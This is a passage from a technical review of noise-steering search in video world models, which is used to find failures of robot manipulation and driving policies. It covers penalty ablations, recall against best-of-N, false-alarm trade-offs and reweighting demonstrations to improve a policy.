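| Nominal | 167.1 | −7.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Best of 10 | 167.4 | −7.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Steering, all penalties | 171.7 | −6.3 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Steering, no spectral penalty | 172.2 | −6.3 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
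| Steering, no isotropy penalty | 187.3 | −5.6 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Classifier guidance | 194.5 | −7.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Steering, no norm penalty | 206.1 | −31.7 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Steering, no penalties | 696.6 | −717.6 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The out-of-distribution score measures the generated picture, not the noise, and lower is better. With all three penalties, the score was slightly above that of ordinary samples, while with none it was four times as high. The norm penalty lowered the score most, and the isotropy penalty somewhat less. Dropping the spectral penalty changed the score by only 0.5, so this experiment gives little reason to include it. It may matter more for Vista, whose noise has far more room for spatial patterns.

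Classifier guidance leaves the initial noise unchanged, so that noise is exactly as typical as in nominal sampling, but the generated images are clearly less normal. They become less normal during denoising, so a check on the initial noise can't detect the problem. The guidance strength is adjustable, and a weaker setting might have caused fewer false alarms, though it would probably also have found fewer failures.

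Seo and colleagues' out-of-distribution score comes from a network trained to estimate the difference between a picture and random noise from a mixture of the two. They add the network's estimate for a clean generated picture to the picture itself to recover a noise vector, and use that vector's squared length as the score. They treat the score as a measure of density, reasoning that a familiar picture should yield something like an ordinary noise vector. But an ordinary noise vector of 1,024 numbers would score about 1,024, and nominal pictures score 167. A clean picture contains no information about the noise, so the network's best estimate of the noise is its average, which is zero. The score is therefore closer to a measure of the network's error on a picture. Networks usually make larger errors on unfamiliar inputs, so the ranking of the methods is still informative, but the size of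 the gaps between them has no simple meaning.

The unpenalised search also strayed much further than it could on Vista. A log-probability of −717.6 means that the noise vector was, at worst, about 10 or 62 units long instead of 32, so it had moved at least 22 units, about half the distance between two random draws. On Vista, clipping keeps the search within 1.5 per cent of that distance. The penalties therefore have less drift to prevent on Vista, and the car experiment probably overstates how much difference they make there.

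The experiment also computed the score with a network trained for the task instead of a VLM, and it ran the gradients through all five denoising steps instead of using the shortcut. Its good result therefore doesn't show whether a VLM's mistakes or a rough gradient would misdirect the search.

### Checking real footage

Nobody can simulate a real street 10,000 times under its true dynamics, so Seo and colleagues rely on video-quality scores to check whether Vista's steered videos stay plausible. The WorldModelBench ratings for physics and common sense fell slightly in the later rounds of the search, and fell further when the search ran without penalties.

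Seo and colleagues also made similar comparisons without a VLM, using three measures from the WorldLens benchmark: whether a moving object keeps its shape and texture, whether its estimated distance changes smoothly, and whether each frame resembles the one before. Steering lowered these scores too, and the penalties prevented much of the decline. WorldLens calculates the measures from image features, so they are less likely to have the same errors as the VLM that guided the search.

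However, they measure steadiness more than physics. A video in which one car glides smoothly through another could do well on all three if both cars keep their shape. WorldModelBench's physics rating is meant to catch such errors, but it depends on the judge noticing them. Neither benchmark calculates forces or checks the motion against a simulator.

In one driving example, the search was for videos in which the gap to the car ahead shrank. With the penalties, the car ahead stayed in place while the test car approached. Without them, the car ahead slid backwards and its body distorted. Reversing would have closed the gap faster, so the penalties led to a somewhat lower score but a more ordinary event.

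Some tests involved steering toward events that shouldn't happen. A search for a spill produced one from the open bag of coffee, but none from a closed bag or from an open bag of sticky sweets, and a version of Vista never trained on collisions could not be steered into generating one. These results are encouraging, but ten rounds from one random draw can't show whether the model would never generate a spill or the search just missed it.

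### Plausible is not the same as likely

Suppose that the beans spill whenever the noise is more than six standard deviations out along one particular direction. A random draw has about a one in a billion chance of landing there. A search can reach that region from an ordinary draw by moving about six units, and if the move is at right angles to the original noise, the length becomes

$$\sqrt{960^2 + 6^2} \approx 960.02.$$

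That is a change of 0.02, whereas random draws vary by 0.71. One direction among 921,600 also has very little effect on the isotropy and spectral averages, so none of the three penalties would prevent the spill. Seo and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their formulas. In 19 effective steps, their search could move the noise as far as 19 units in one direction, to a region with a probability of about $10^{-80}$, and add only 0.19 to the length.

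The calculation doesn't show that steered failures are usually this rare. The probability of a spill is the total probability of all the noise that leads to one, and thousands of directions may do so. A search would also find a spill that happens in 5 per cent of random videos, perhaps after a step or two, and neither the penalties nor the final video would distinguish it from a rare one.

The car experiment is the best available reply. Its labels came from 10,000 simulations per drive, so a failure much rarer than one in 10,000 would usually have been labeled impossible. A crash that required ten particular wrong turns, for instance, would have a probability of at most $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. If steering had regularly found crashes like that, its false-alarm rate would have been high, but it wasn't. In that small world, at least, random simulation could have found most of the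 same failures with enough runs.

It is uncertain how well this carries over to Vista. The car's world model has 1,024 noise numbers, and steering is its only real source of chance. Far more strange things can happen on a street. One in 10,000 is also rare, and a tester may care a great deal whether a spill happens that rarely or one time in ten.

Long tasks add another problem, because the penalties apply to each segment's noise separately. If the search finds an unfavorable outcome with a one-in-five chance in each of ten consecutive Ctrl-World segments, no segment looks unusual, but the whole sequence has a probability of about one in ten million. The car's drives were also chains of single steps, so their results are somewhat more reassuring on this point.

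Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Where World Models Break*, where they search for valid starting conditions and actions for which a world model predicts the future badly. They state that "validity does not imply prevalence". They then rerun the worst cases with new random seeds and test slightly altered versions. On a task where an agent pushes a block, the neighbours of the worst cases had an average error of 1.25, against at most 0.61 around comparison cases, so the failures weren't isolated. A tester could do something similar with steered videos by adding a little fresh randomness to the final noise and checking whether the beans still spill. If the spill vanishes, it depended on a very exact choice of noise. If it persists, the result is more robust, but its frequency is still unknown.

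### Looking for the most likely failure

An older method puts likelihood into the search itself. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a way to find the most likely path to a failure in a simulator, and applies it to near mid-air collisions in tests of a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

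$$\max_{a_0,\ldots,a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E.$$

Here $s$ is the state of the simulation and $E$ is the set of failures, such as collisions. The environment, not the system under test, takes the actions $a$. In a driving test, these might be a pedestrian's movements.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a closed-loop test. At each step, a reinforcement learning program chooses the environment's next action, the simulator carries it out, and the system under test responds. The simulator then returns the action's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred, and both determine the reward. A crash that requires a pedestrian to leap sideways therefore earns a lower reward than one in which the pedestrian walks slightly faster than usual. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars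 and found that deep reinforcement learning took less effort than the earlier tree search and discovered failures that were more likely to occur.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a program rewarded for likely behaviour may learn to choose only likely actions and never reach a failure. The usual fix is to also reward it for getting closer to a failure, for example by reducing the distance between the car and the pedestrian, but for some failures no such measure is easy to write. They instead used an exploration algorithm called go-explore, and found failures in pedestrian-crossing scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. For steered video, a VLM's score can similarly signal that a failure is getting closer, since it can rise before any beans have spilled.

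Adding the likelihood of the noise to the steered search in the same way would fail. Noise density is highest at zero, so rewarding it would shrink the noise towards the region that gave blurred people on Vista. Although a pedestrian's most likely movement is a sensible one, the generator never encounters the densest noise vector. It might be better to reward failures that need only a small push along the search direction, although a short search from one random start would give only a rough estimate of how far out the failure lies.

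### Estimating the probability of a failure

Adaptive stress testing finds a likely failure but doesn't give the total probability of failing. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, estimates that total. The tester draws noise from a different distribution $q$, in which failures are common, and gives each result a weight to correct for the change:

$$\hat{P}(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in video } i]\;\frac{p(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i)}{q(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i)}.$$

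In the six-standard-deviation example, the tester could shift the noise by six units along the dangerous direction. About half the videos would then show a spill. A spill right at the boundary would have a weight of $e^{-18}$, or about 15 in a billion, and spills further past it would have smaller weights. The average over all the videos would be about one in a billion. A hundred videos would give this figure with a standard error of about 26 per cent. Generating them with Vista would take two to three hours, whereas ordinary sampling would need about three billion videos for a good chance of seeing one spill.

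The noise found by a steered search could supply the direction for such a shift, but Seo and colleagues do not attempt this. It would be much harder than in the example, where the dangerous direction is known exactly. If noise in other directions can also cause spills, draws shifted in only one direction will rarely include those spills, and the estimate will usually be too low without any sign of a problem.

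Larger changes to the noise make the weights unusable. If the tester increased the standard deviation of all 921,600 numbers by 1 per cent, the weights would typically differ by factors of several hundred thousand, and the result would depend on a handful of videos. It is safer to change the noise in only a few directions, taken from several searches with different random starts.

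## Steered search against random sampling in driving and manipulation

Seo and colleagues compared their search with best-of-N sampling on 300 driving clips and on robot attempts that had failed in reality. With the same number of generated videos, the search produced the target event more often in both settings. On the robot tasks, it raised recall, the share of real failures that also appeared in generated video, from 54 to 94 per cent. That figure covers only failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how often the search wrongly flags a safe action as a failure.

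### Driving clips that end in the target event

The driving test uses moments just before an event. To find them, Seo and colleagues ran Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, on a large collection of driving footage from NVIDIA. They then used a text-matching program to pick out the clips whose written reasoning was closest to a description of each event. People watched these clips, checked that the event occurred and marked when. The test starts from the frame 2.5 seconds earlier, so the event falls within a single Vista clip.

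This produced 100 cases in eight categories: a pedestrian crosses the road, a cyclist crosses the road, a vehicle merges from the next lane, an oncoming vehicle stops at an intersection, the car ahead gets closer, the car ahead pulls away, the car ahead runs a stop sign, or a traffic light changes. Several of these events are harmless, so this part of the test measures how well the search can bring about a named event, dangerous or not. Seo and colleagues drew another 200 cases, which lead up to crashes, at random from the annotated collisions in a dashcam collection published by the company Nexar.

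Steering ran for 20 rounds on each case, and best-of-N had the same budget. Each search takes about half an hour, so 300 cases take roughly 150 hours on one H100, not counting the random samples or the version without noise penalties.

WorldModelBench and Gemini, which the search doesn't use, then rated how well the videos matched the event descriptions. Both scored the steered videos higher than the best random ones. Removing the noise penalties lowered the video quality and also the match on WorldModelBench. This is a little surprising, because a search without penalties is freer to raise its own score. A likely explanation is reward hacking, in which the search may raise that score through distortions that an outside judge doesn't count as the event.

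Even with the penalties, video quality declined in the later rounds, which doesn't happen with best-of-N. Since the average score rises over the rounds, the search will often return a video from a late round. A tester could save the video from every round and use the earliest one that clearly shows the event.

The bigger weakness is that the event really happened in all 300 clips, so the test includes no scene where a pedestrian crossing would have been impossible. A generator that put a pedestrian in front of the car in every scene would match the pedestrian descriptions very well. The match ratings are also on a graded scale rather than yes-or-no, so they don't give a recall figure for driving.

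### Failed robot attempts

The manipulation test has a clearer outcome. It covers six tasks, including the coffee bag, pouring beans, stacking blocks and taking a knife from under a spoon. In the fifth, the robot puts a knife into a light plastic bowl, which is hard because the knife is unevenly balanced and the bowl tips easily. The sixth is the coffee-bag task with an open bag of gummy sweets.

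Seo and colleagues collected 100 failed attempts across these tasks. They gave Ctrl-World the first image and recorded actions from each attempt, and people judged whether the generated video also ended in failure. Steering ran for ten rounds.

The rise from 54 to 94 per cent is far too large to be chance. With 100 attempts, the 95 per cent intervals are about 44 to 63 per cent and 87 to 97 per cent. Steering also detected more failures across the individual tasks, but with about 17 attempts per task, one attempt changes a task's recall by six points. Robometer, the general-purpose judge of robot videos, gave the steered videos lower scores for progress and success than the random ones, although the actions were the same.

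Seo and colleagues don't say whether the people judging the videos knew which method had produced them. A spill is usually obvious, but some generated videos are ambiguous, and a judge who expects a failure is more likely to see one.

### Which baseline scored 54 per cent

Seo and colleagues do not name the baseline for the lower of their two recall figures, 54 per cent. Their main experiments compare steering with best-of-N at an equal budget, which would make the baseline the best of ten random videos. However, their task-by-task results also compare steering with a single nominal video, so the figure could come from that instead, which would lead to a rather different conclusion.

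Suppose it is the best of ten whole rollouts, and that the selection always picks out a failure if the batch contains one. If every action had the same chance $p$ of failing in one random video, then

$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.54, \qquad p \approx 0.075,$$

and random sampling would need 37 videos per attempt to reach 94 per cent. In reality the chance surely varies between attempts. Random sampling then finds the easy failures early and leaves the hard ones, so it would need more than 37. On this reading, ten rounds of steering are worth at least 37 random videos.

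If the 54 per cent comes from one nominal video, some of the improvement comes from having ten tries instead of one. If every attempt had the same 54 per cent chance of failing in each random video, ten videos would detect over 99.9 per cent of the failures, more than steering did. But Seo and colleagues report that steering also detected substantially more than best-of-N, so the failures must then be very unevenly spread, with some attempts failing in nearly every random video and others in hardly any. Steering would still have an advantage on an equal budget, but it would be smaller than 40 points.

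The failures that random sampling missed, which explain its low baseline, were probably not extremely rare ones. An action that failed in its only real attempt probably fails more often than one time in a thousand. If the true failure rates of different actions were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, most of the recorded failures would come from the riskier actions. A perfectly accurate world model would then reproduce 67 per cent of the recorded failures in a single video, and about 98 per cent at least once in ten videos.

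A best-of-ten recall of 54 per cent would be far below that, and would suggest that Ctrl-World understates the risk of these actions. Seo and colleagues describe its random videos as often overly optimistic. The search may therefore partly correct the model's optimism, which is useful to a tester but different from discovering outcomes that are rare in reality. Guo and colleagues found the opposite bias, with imagined success rates well below real ones. But they ran policies in closed loop on other tasks and used a version without this extra training, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

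### Is the budget really equal?

On Vista, a round of steering takes slightly longer than generating a random video because it requires a gradient through the judge, but the difference could be larger with Ctrl-World. Ctrl-World's noise has one sixteenth as many numbers as Vista's, so generating a segment should be quicker and the judge should take up a larger share of the total time. Seo and colleagues report running times only for Vista.

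If judging a Ctrl-World video took as long as generating it, ten rounds of steering would take as long as 15 random videos. If the 54 per cent is a best-of-ten figure, this difference in time isn't enough to explain the result, because five extra videos would raise recall to at most 69 per cent by the same calculation as before.

Best-of-N needs no gradient, so the tester could score the robot videos with a stronger commercial model instead of the small open one used in this comparison. The stronger model might pick a better video from each batch.

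Seo and colleagues also compared the two methods with a larger budget for random sampling, using five driving cases of unusual events, including a pedestrian crossing, a traffic light changing and a collision. For each case, they generated 40 random videos and reported the best result, while steering ran for 20 rounds. Gemini still rated the steered videos as a better match. At one to two minutes per video, random sampling would take 40 to 80 minutes per case, compared with about 30 minutes for steering.

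This answers the objection about computing time fairly well for Vista, though only for five cases. It provides less evidence about rare events, because nobody measured how often the model produces them. Even if none of the 40 random videos had shown the event, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability would still be 7 per cent. Gemini's ratings are also graded, so a lower rating for the random videos doesn't mean that none of them contained the event.

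A more informative test would generate 300 random videos for each of the five cases, count how many show the event, and check whether the search keeps succeeding as the events get rarer. This would take 25 to 50 hours on one H100, compared with about 150 hours for steering the 300 main driving cases.

### Successful attempts that the search flagged

Seo and colleagues also ran the search on robot attempts that had succeeded, to check that it did not report a failure for every action, which would give a recall of 100 per cent. The search generated failures for some of these attempts, but not all.

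They argue that the share of successes flagged this way is not strictly a false-alarm rate. The cameras show only part of the scene, so a risky movement can succeed by luck, for instance because the bag was nearly empty. They found that many of the flagged attempts did involve risky movements.

The argument is reasonable, since an action that spills half the time also succeeds half the time, and one success doesn't make it safe. But it also makes the method hard to fault on this data. A flagged attempt counts as a detection if it failed and may count as a hidden risk if it succeeded. The recorded outcomes don't show whether a flagged success was lucky or whether the generated video was flawed or misjudged. Repeated simulation settled such cases for the simulated car, but there is no equivalent test for the coffee bag.

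Repeating the flagged actions on the real robot would show whether most of them are risky at all, though it wouldn't settle the rarest cases. If an action spills coffee 20 per cent of the time and a tester repeats it 20 times with different amounts of coffee in the bag, the chance of seeing at least one spill is about 99 per cent. This would take about 80 minutes per action at the 14.8 attempts an hour that Sandhu and colleagues recorded with people resetting the scene.

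The false-alarm rate matters a great deal to anyone using the results. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 actions really fail, and that the search detects 94 of them:

| Share of successful actions flagged (invented for illustration) | Successful actions flagged | Failed actions flagged | Share of flagged actions that really failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 94 | 68% |
| 30% | 270 | 94 | 26% |
| 60% | 540 | 94 | 15% |

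Recall is the same in every row. Someone deciding which videos to watch might accept the middle row, since it leaves only 364 of 1,000 actions to review. But an automatic rule that rejected every flagged action would throw out nearly three good actions for each bad one.

Long tasks make false alarms more likely. If the search runs separately on each one-second segment, a 15-second task gives it 15 chances to produce a failure that couldn't happen in reality. A false-alarm rate of only 2 per cent per segment would compound to about 26 per cent over the whole task. The share of successes flagged should therefore be compared between tasks of similar length.

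### Events the model has never learned

Steering would be of little use if it could produce a collision in any scene by altering the noise enough. Seo and colleagues tested this by steering two versions of Vista towards collisions: the original, which had no training on collisions, and one they had trained further on footage that included them.

Even with steering, the original model's videos matched the description of a collision less well than random samples from the collision-trained version. In one example of a near-collision, the other vehicle disappeared from the original model's video, while the collision-trained model showed the crash. Seo and colleagues conclude that the search finds only events that the model's learned distribution supports.

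This is good evidence that the search doesn't create crashes from nothing, but the two models differ in more than their exposure to crashes. The additional training ran for 13,750 steps of 256 examples each and also used a lot of ordinary driving footage. Seo and colleagues note that the untuned models can produce poorer motion and images in their test scenes, so the original Vista may be worse at these scenes in general. A third version, trained on the same footage with the crashes removed, would separate the two explanations.

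The vanishing car is also a problem for anyone using such a model as a test. The video is physically impossible but shows no collision, so a judge asked about collisions would answer "no" and the manoeuvre would pass. People tend to check the videos that show a crash, so they would miss this one.

UNISafe, the detector for unfamiliar inputs in *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models*, targets gaps of this kind. It decides which predictions to distrust using conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating a cut-off on example data. A tester could ignore a clean steered result in any scene that such a detector flagged. The Vista experiments don't include one, so they don't show whether UNISafe would catch a vanishing car.

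The robot experiments include similar checks, in which neither the closed coffee bag nor the open bag of sticky sweets spilled under steering. The closed bag is more convincing, because the beans can't get out and none of the six training tasks uses a closed bag. Seo and colleagues describe the sweets as having a smaller risk of spilling, so the search may have missed a spill. Both checks are individual examples, so they don't provide a rate.

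### World models tuned on the tested tasks

The 94 per cent figure comes from a version of Ctrl-World that Seo and colleagues trained on the same six tasks. They recorded 1,040 attempts with a person controlling the arm, between 100 and 250 per task, including both failures and successes. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 64 examples each, or roughly 600 examples per recorded attempt if they all came from these recordings. The model had therefore learned in detail how these particular objects fall, tip and spill.

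This limits what a tester can expect on a new task, but it doesn't make the comparison between the two methods unfair, because best-of-N used the same model. Making about 170 attempts, the average per task, would take nearly 12 hours at 14.8 attempts an hour, and some of them have to fail. The search can then find known kinds of failure in new arrangements, such as a spill from a bag in a different position. It is less likely to find a kind of failure that nobody recorded, which might be what a tester most wants.

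The driving tests may also overlap with the training data. Seo and colleagues trained Vista on Nexar's collision footage and took their 200 collision tests from the same dataset, without stating whether they kept the test clips out of training. If they didn't, the model may have memorised some of the crashes. That would probably raise the scores for random sampling as well as steering, so the results would overstate how well either method works on an unfamiliar road.

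### A steered verdict beside a success rate

A success rate like those in *WorldGym* estimates how often a policy succeeds in the world model. A steered verdict records only whether the search found a video of one named event within its budget, given one starting scene and one fixed action sequence. A steered recall of 94 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the actions fail 94 per cent of the time, or that an action is 94 per cent safe if the search doesn't find the event.

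The two results are most useful together. For a single action sequence, a tester who has drawn 20 random videos and also run a search could read them like this:

| 20 random videos | Steered search | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Several spills | Spill | The action is risky in the world model, and the random videos give a rough rate |
| No spills | Spill | The model can generate a spill, probably in fewer than 14% of videos; someone should watch the steered video |
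| No spills | No spill | Neither method found a spill, provided that the model has learned to generate spills at all |
| Several spills | No spill | The search missed a known failure, so the random videos are the better guide |

Steering adds the most in the second row, because two actions that each produce 20 random videos without a failure have the same success rate. Seo and colleagues show examples in which some candidate actions lead to a failure under steering and others stay safe.

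A search's result depends on its random start, so a search that finds no failure is weaker evidence than a steered failure that someone has watched and confirmed. If each search independently had a 70 per cent chance of finding a possible spill, three searches from different starts would miss it about 3 per cent of the time. The real chance varies from scene to scene, and searches from almost every start may miss some spills. A tester should therefore record the number of searches and rounds with the result, for example "no spill in three searches of ten rounds", rather than just marking the action as safe.

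## Improving a policy with the failures found

A generated spill can also be used in training. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on successful demonstrations, but gave less weight to any demonstration whose actions led to a failure under steering. The resulting policy succeeded in 71 per cent of real trials, compared with 39 per cent for a policy trained on the same demonstrations with equal weights. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from steering, because they didn't test any simpler way of picking out the risky demonstrations.

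### Turning failures into weights

A policy that imitates a lucky demonstration, such as one that drops the coffee bag from a height without a spill, will learn the risky action too. To find such cases, Seo and colleagues took 40 successful demonstrations of each of their six tasks, replayed the recorded actions in Ctrl-World and steered each video towards failure. Demonstrations that survived the search got a weight of 1.0, and those that failed got 0.1. Fine-tuning then minimised a weighted loss:

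$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[w(o,a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}(\theta;o,a)\big],\qquad w(o,a)=\begin{cases}1.0 & \text{no failure found}\\ 0.1 & \text{failure found.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ is an observation, $a$ is the chunk of actions that followed it, and $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}$ is the flow-matching loss. π0.5 starts from random numbers and gradually moves them towards a usable chunk of actions. The loss measures how far these moves are from ones that would lead to the demonstrated actions.

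The generated video affects training only through the weight. The policy never trains on generated frames, so it can't learn their visual errors. But a single weight for the whole demonstration is crude. If the bag spills in the last second, the careful grasp at the start also gets a weight of 0.1. The policy also doesn't learn how to recover from a tipping bag unless a demonstration includes a recovery.

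### A worked example

Suppose that 24 of the 40 coffee-bag demonstrations drop the bag and 16 lower it gently, all from similar starting scenes. A policy trained with flow matching can learn both methods instead of averaging them. If trained well, it should use each method about as often as that method's share of the total training weight. With all demonstrations weighted equally, it would drop the bag about 60 per cent of the time.

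Seo and colleagues apply the weights twice, by drawing low-weight demonstrations less often and by scaling down their loss. If the two effects multiply, a flagged demonstration has an effective weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1. For some invented filters, the policy would drop the bag this often:

| Filter | Drops flagged | Gentle placements flagged | Policy drops the bag (weight 0.1) | Policy drops the bag (weight 0.01) |
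|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 16 | 60% | 60% |
| Misses many risky actions | 13 of 24 | 0 of 16 | 43% | 41% |
| Misses few, with some false alarms | 22 of 24 | 4 of 16 | 25% | 16% |
| Perfect | 24 of 24 | 0 of 16 | 13% | 1% |

If dropping the object causes a spill 50 per cent of the time and placing it gently causes one 5 per cent of the time, the policy trained without a filter would spill in 32 per cent of trials. The filter with a few misses and false alarms would reduce this to 12 per cent at the lower weight.

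Missed drops do more damage here than false alarms. Each flagged example has an effective weight of 0.01, so the two drops that the filter missed have as much influence as 200 flagged ones. The four wrongly flagged placements still leave 12 good examples to copy. This is a reason to prefer a search with high recall, even if it sometimes flags safe actions.

The weights help only where the demonstrations include a safer alternative. If every demonstration with the bag near the table's edge ends in a drop, and the search flags them all, the policy has nothing better to copy and just trains less on that situation.

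### From 39 to 71 per cent

Seo and colleagues ran each policy 20 times on each of the six tasks, for 120 real rollouts per policy. The success rates correspond to about 47 successes with equal weights and 85 with the steered weights. If the rollouts are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is

$$0.71-0.39\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.39\times0.61}{120}+\frac{0.71\times0.29}{120}}\ \approx\ 0.32\pm0.12.$$

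The true gain is therefore probably between 20 and 44 percentage points. Success also rose on every task, which would happen by chance only about one time in 64 if the two policies were equally good. The gain on any single task is much less certain, with a margin of roughly 29 points either way.

This interval accounts only for chance variation in the trials. Fine-tuning on the same data with different random seeds can produce somewhat different policies, and measuring that variation would require training several policies of each kind.

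### The missing control

Seo and colleagues trained their comparison policy, which they call "nominal", with a weight of 1.0 on every demonstration, not with weights from ordinary imagined rollouts. The experiment therefore compares filtering the demonstrations with not filtering them, and several filters that need less computation might have produced some of the same gain.

The most direct control would keep the demonstrations, weights and training the same but replace the search with the best of ten ordinary rollouts. Another would ask people to mark the risky demonstrations after watching the originals, since they can see that a bag fell from a height without a world model. A third would train a policy with the low weights assigned at random, to show whether concentrating on fewer demonstrations matters by itself.

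A small classifier would also be worth testing, since it could predict failure directly from the first image and the actions, without generating video. Seo and colleagues trained Ctrl-World on 1,040 attempts at these tasks, including failures. The steered weights already benefit indirectly from those attempts, and the classifier could be trained on them too.

These comparisons would need more trials, because the gaps would probably be smaller. For example, if an ordinary-rollout filter reached 60 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 11-point difference would require about 290 rollouts per policy, or nearly 20 hours of robot time at 14.8 rollouts an hour.

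Steering would probably beat ordinary rollouts in such a test, since Ctrl-World's random videos missed many real failures. But better training data can also correct a world model's optimistic bias, as *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found with the same world model and policy.

Researchers used two versions of Ctrl-World to replay the actions from 50 five-second clips in which the robot touched something. The version trained only on expert demonstrations of the tasks predicted success in 11 of the 20 clips that had actually failed. After further training on the policy's own attempts, which included many failures, the model made this mistake in one of the 20. It correctly predicted 26 of the 30 real successes, down from 28. Twenty failures is a small sample, and short clips are easier than whole tasks, but the result suggests that ordinary rollouts from a well-trained world model could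 be a strong filter.

### Imitating imagined successes

VLAW uses imagined rollouts to find successes to copy. Guo, Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned π0.5 on 25 demonstrations of each of five tasks: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. They then ran two rounds of the following procedure:

1. Run the policy 50 times per task on the real robot.
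2. Train Ctrl-World on those attempts, mixed with the original DROID data.
3. Generate 500 ordinary rollouts per task, with the policy and the world model taking turns.
4. Keep the rollouts that a VLM judges successful.
5. Fine-tune the policy on the real and imagined successes.

The loss has the same form as Seo and colleagues', but it gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0. The team trained the judge, a Qwen3-VL model, on real attempts from the first round. In a manual check, the judge labeled 8 of 18 failures as successes when asked for a yes or no. The team therefore kept a rollout only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8, which let far fewer failures through.

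Unlike Seo and colleagues, they included a control that isolates the world model's contribution. It used the same number of real attempts and trained only on the real successes:

| Policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes only | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| Real and imagined successes | 74.4% | 86.8% |

The starting policy succeeded 46.0 per cent of the time. With 50 trials per task, the final 11.6-point advantage has a margin of error of about 7 points. After one round of real attempts, adding imagined rollouts was roughly as good as running a second round. At 14.8 attempts an hour, that second round would take about 17 hours for the five tasks.

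Copying only successes shifts a policy away from risky actions in proportion to how often they fail. In the coffee-bag example, a policy that starts by dropping the bag 60 per cent of the time would drop it about 44 per cent of the time after one round of this filtering and 29 per cent after two. But if both methods spilled less than 1 per cent of the time, filtering would hardly change how often the policy used each. A steered search could still flag the drop, even if it spilled only one time in 10,000.

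Training on imagined successes also depends on the video matching the actions. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), which builds on VLAW, compares generated video with a simulator's replay of the same actions and finds that the video can appear to show progress on the task even when the motion doesn't match the actions. A policy that copies those actions may learn behavior that fails on a real robot, so the method checks each rollout for both progress and agreement with the actions. Steered failures would benefit from the same check, since a spill that the recorded actions didn't cause shouldn't count against those actions.

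### Reinforcement learning in generated video

*World-Gymnast* uses reinforcement learning instead, so failures also contribute to training. For each starting picture and instruction, the policy generates a group of eight rollouts in the WorldGym world model. GPT-4o gives each rollout a reward $r_k$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the program compares it with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_k=\frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}.$$

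Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes actions with a positive $\hat{A}_k$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The team tested the result on a real WidowX arm and compared it with three other ways of training:

| Task | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and filtered imagined successes | Reinforcement learning in a physics simulator | Reinforcement learning in the world model |
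|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The simulator training even used replicas of these four tasks, whereas the world-model training did not include these tasks. Copying imagined successes helped far less than in VLAW. *World-Gymnast* suggests that the copied data contained too many errors from the world model and the judge. VLAW also retrained its world model on real attempts and started from a much better policy.

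Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to rare failures. World-Gymnast skips any group in which all eight rollouts get the same reward, because there is nothing to compare. If a policy fails in 2 per cent of rollouts, about 85 per cent of its groups contain no failure, and the policy learns nothing from them. If one rollout in eight fails, its $\hat{A}_k$ is about −2.5, while each success gets about +0.35. Steering could supply more failures, but a fair comparison would require steering all eight rollouts. Steering only one would penalise its actions for bad luck that didn't affect the other seven.

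Reinforcement learning also changes which situations the world model has to predict. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out that a fixed world model fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits. Seo and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they test recorded human actions. But their weights don't address new mistakes that the fine-tuned policy makes. Addressing those would require another round of testing.

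World-Gymnast can also overfit to a narrow set of tasks. Training on the opening images of the four test scenes raised the success rate for closing the drawer from 62 to 100 per cent, but performance on the other tasks generally fell.

### How much adversarial data to use

Seo and colleagues tested policy improvement only on robot arms. For driving, the closest evidence comes from *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, November 2026). Its system reconstructs a recorded street in 3D, inserts a car that gets in the test car's way, and renders the new camera views, rather than generating video with a world model. It keeps only conflicts that the test car could have avoided, and adds a safe path for the policy to imitate.

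The team fine-tuned three driving models on different mixtures of original and adversarial scenes, with equal training for each. The collision rates below come from tests on fixed camera footage with adversarial cars. The driving scores come from closed-loop tests and combine the share of the route completed with safety and comfort. Higher scores are better.

| Model and measure | 0% adversarial | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
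|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, collisions | 19.3% | 17.6% | 18.1% | 17.0% | 16.9% |
| UniAD, driving score | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
| VAD, collisions | 21.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 19.5% |
| VAD, driving score | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
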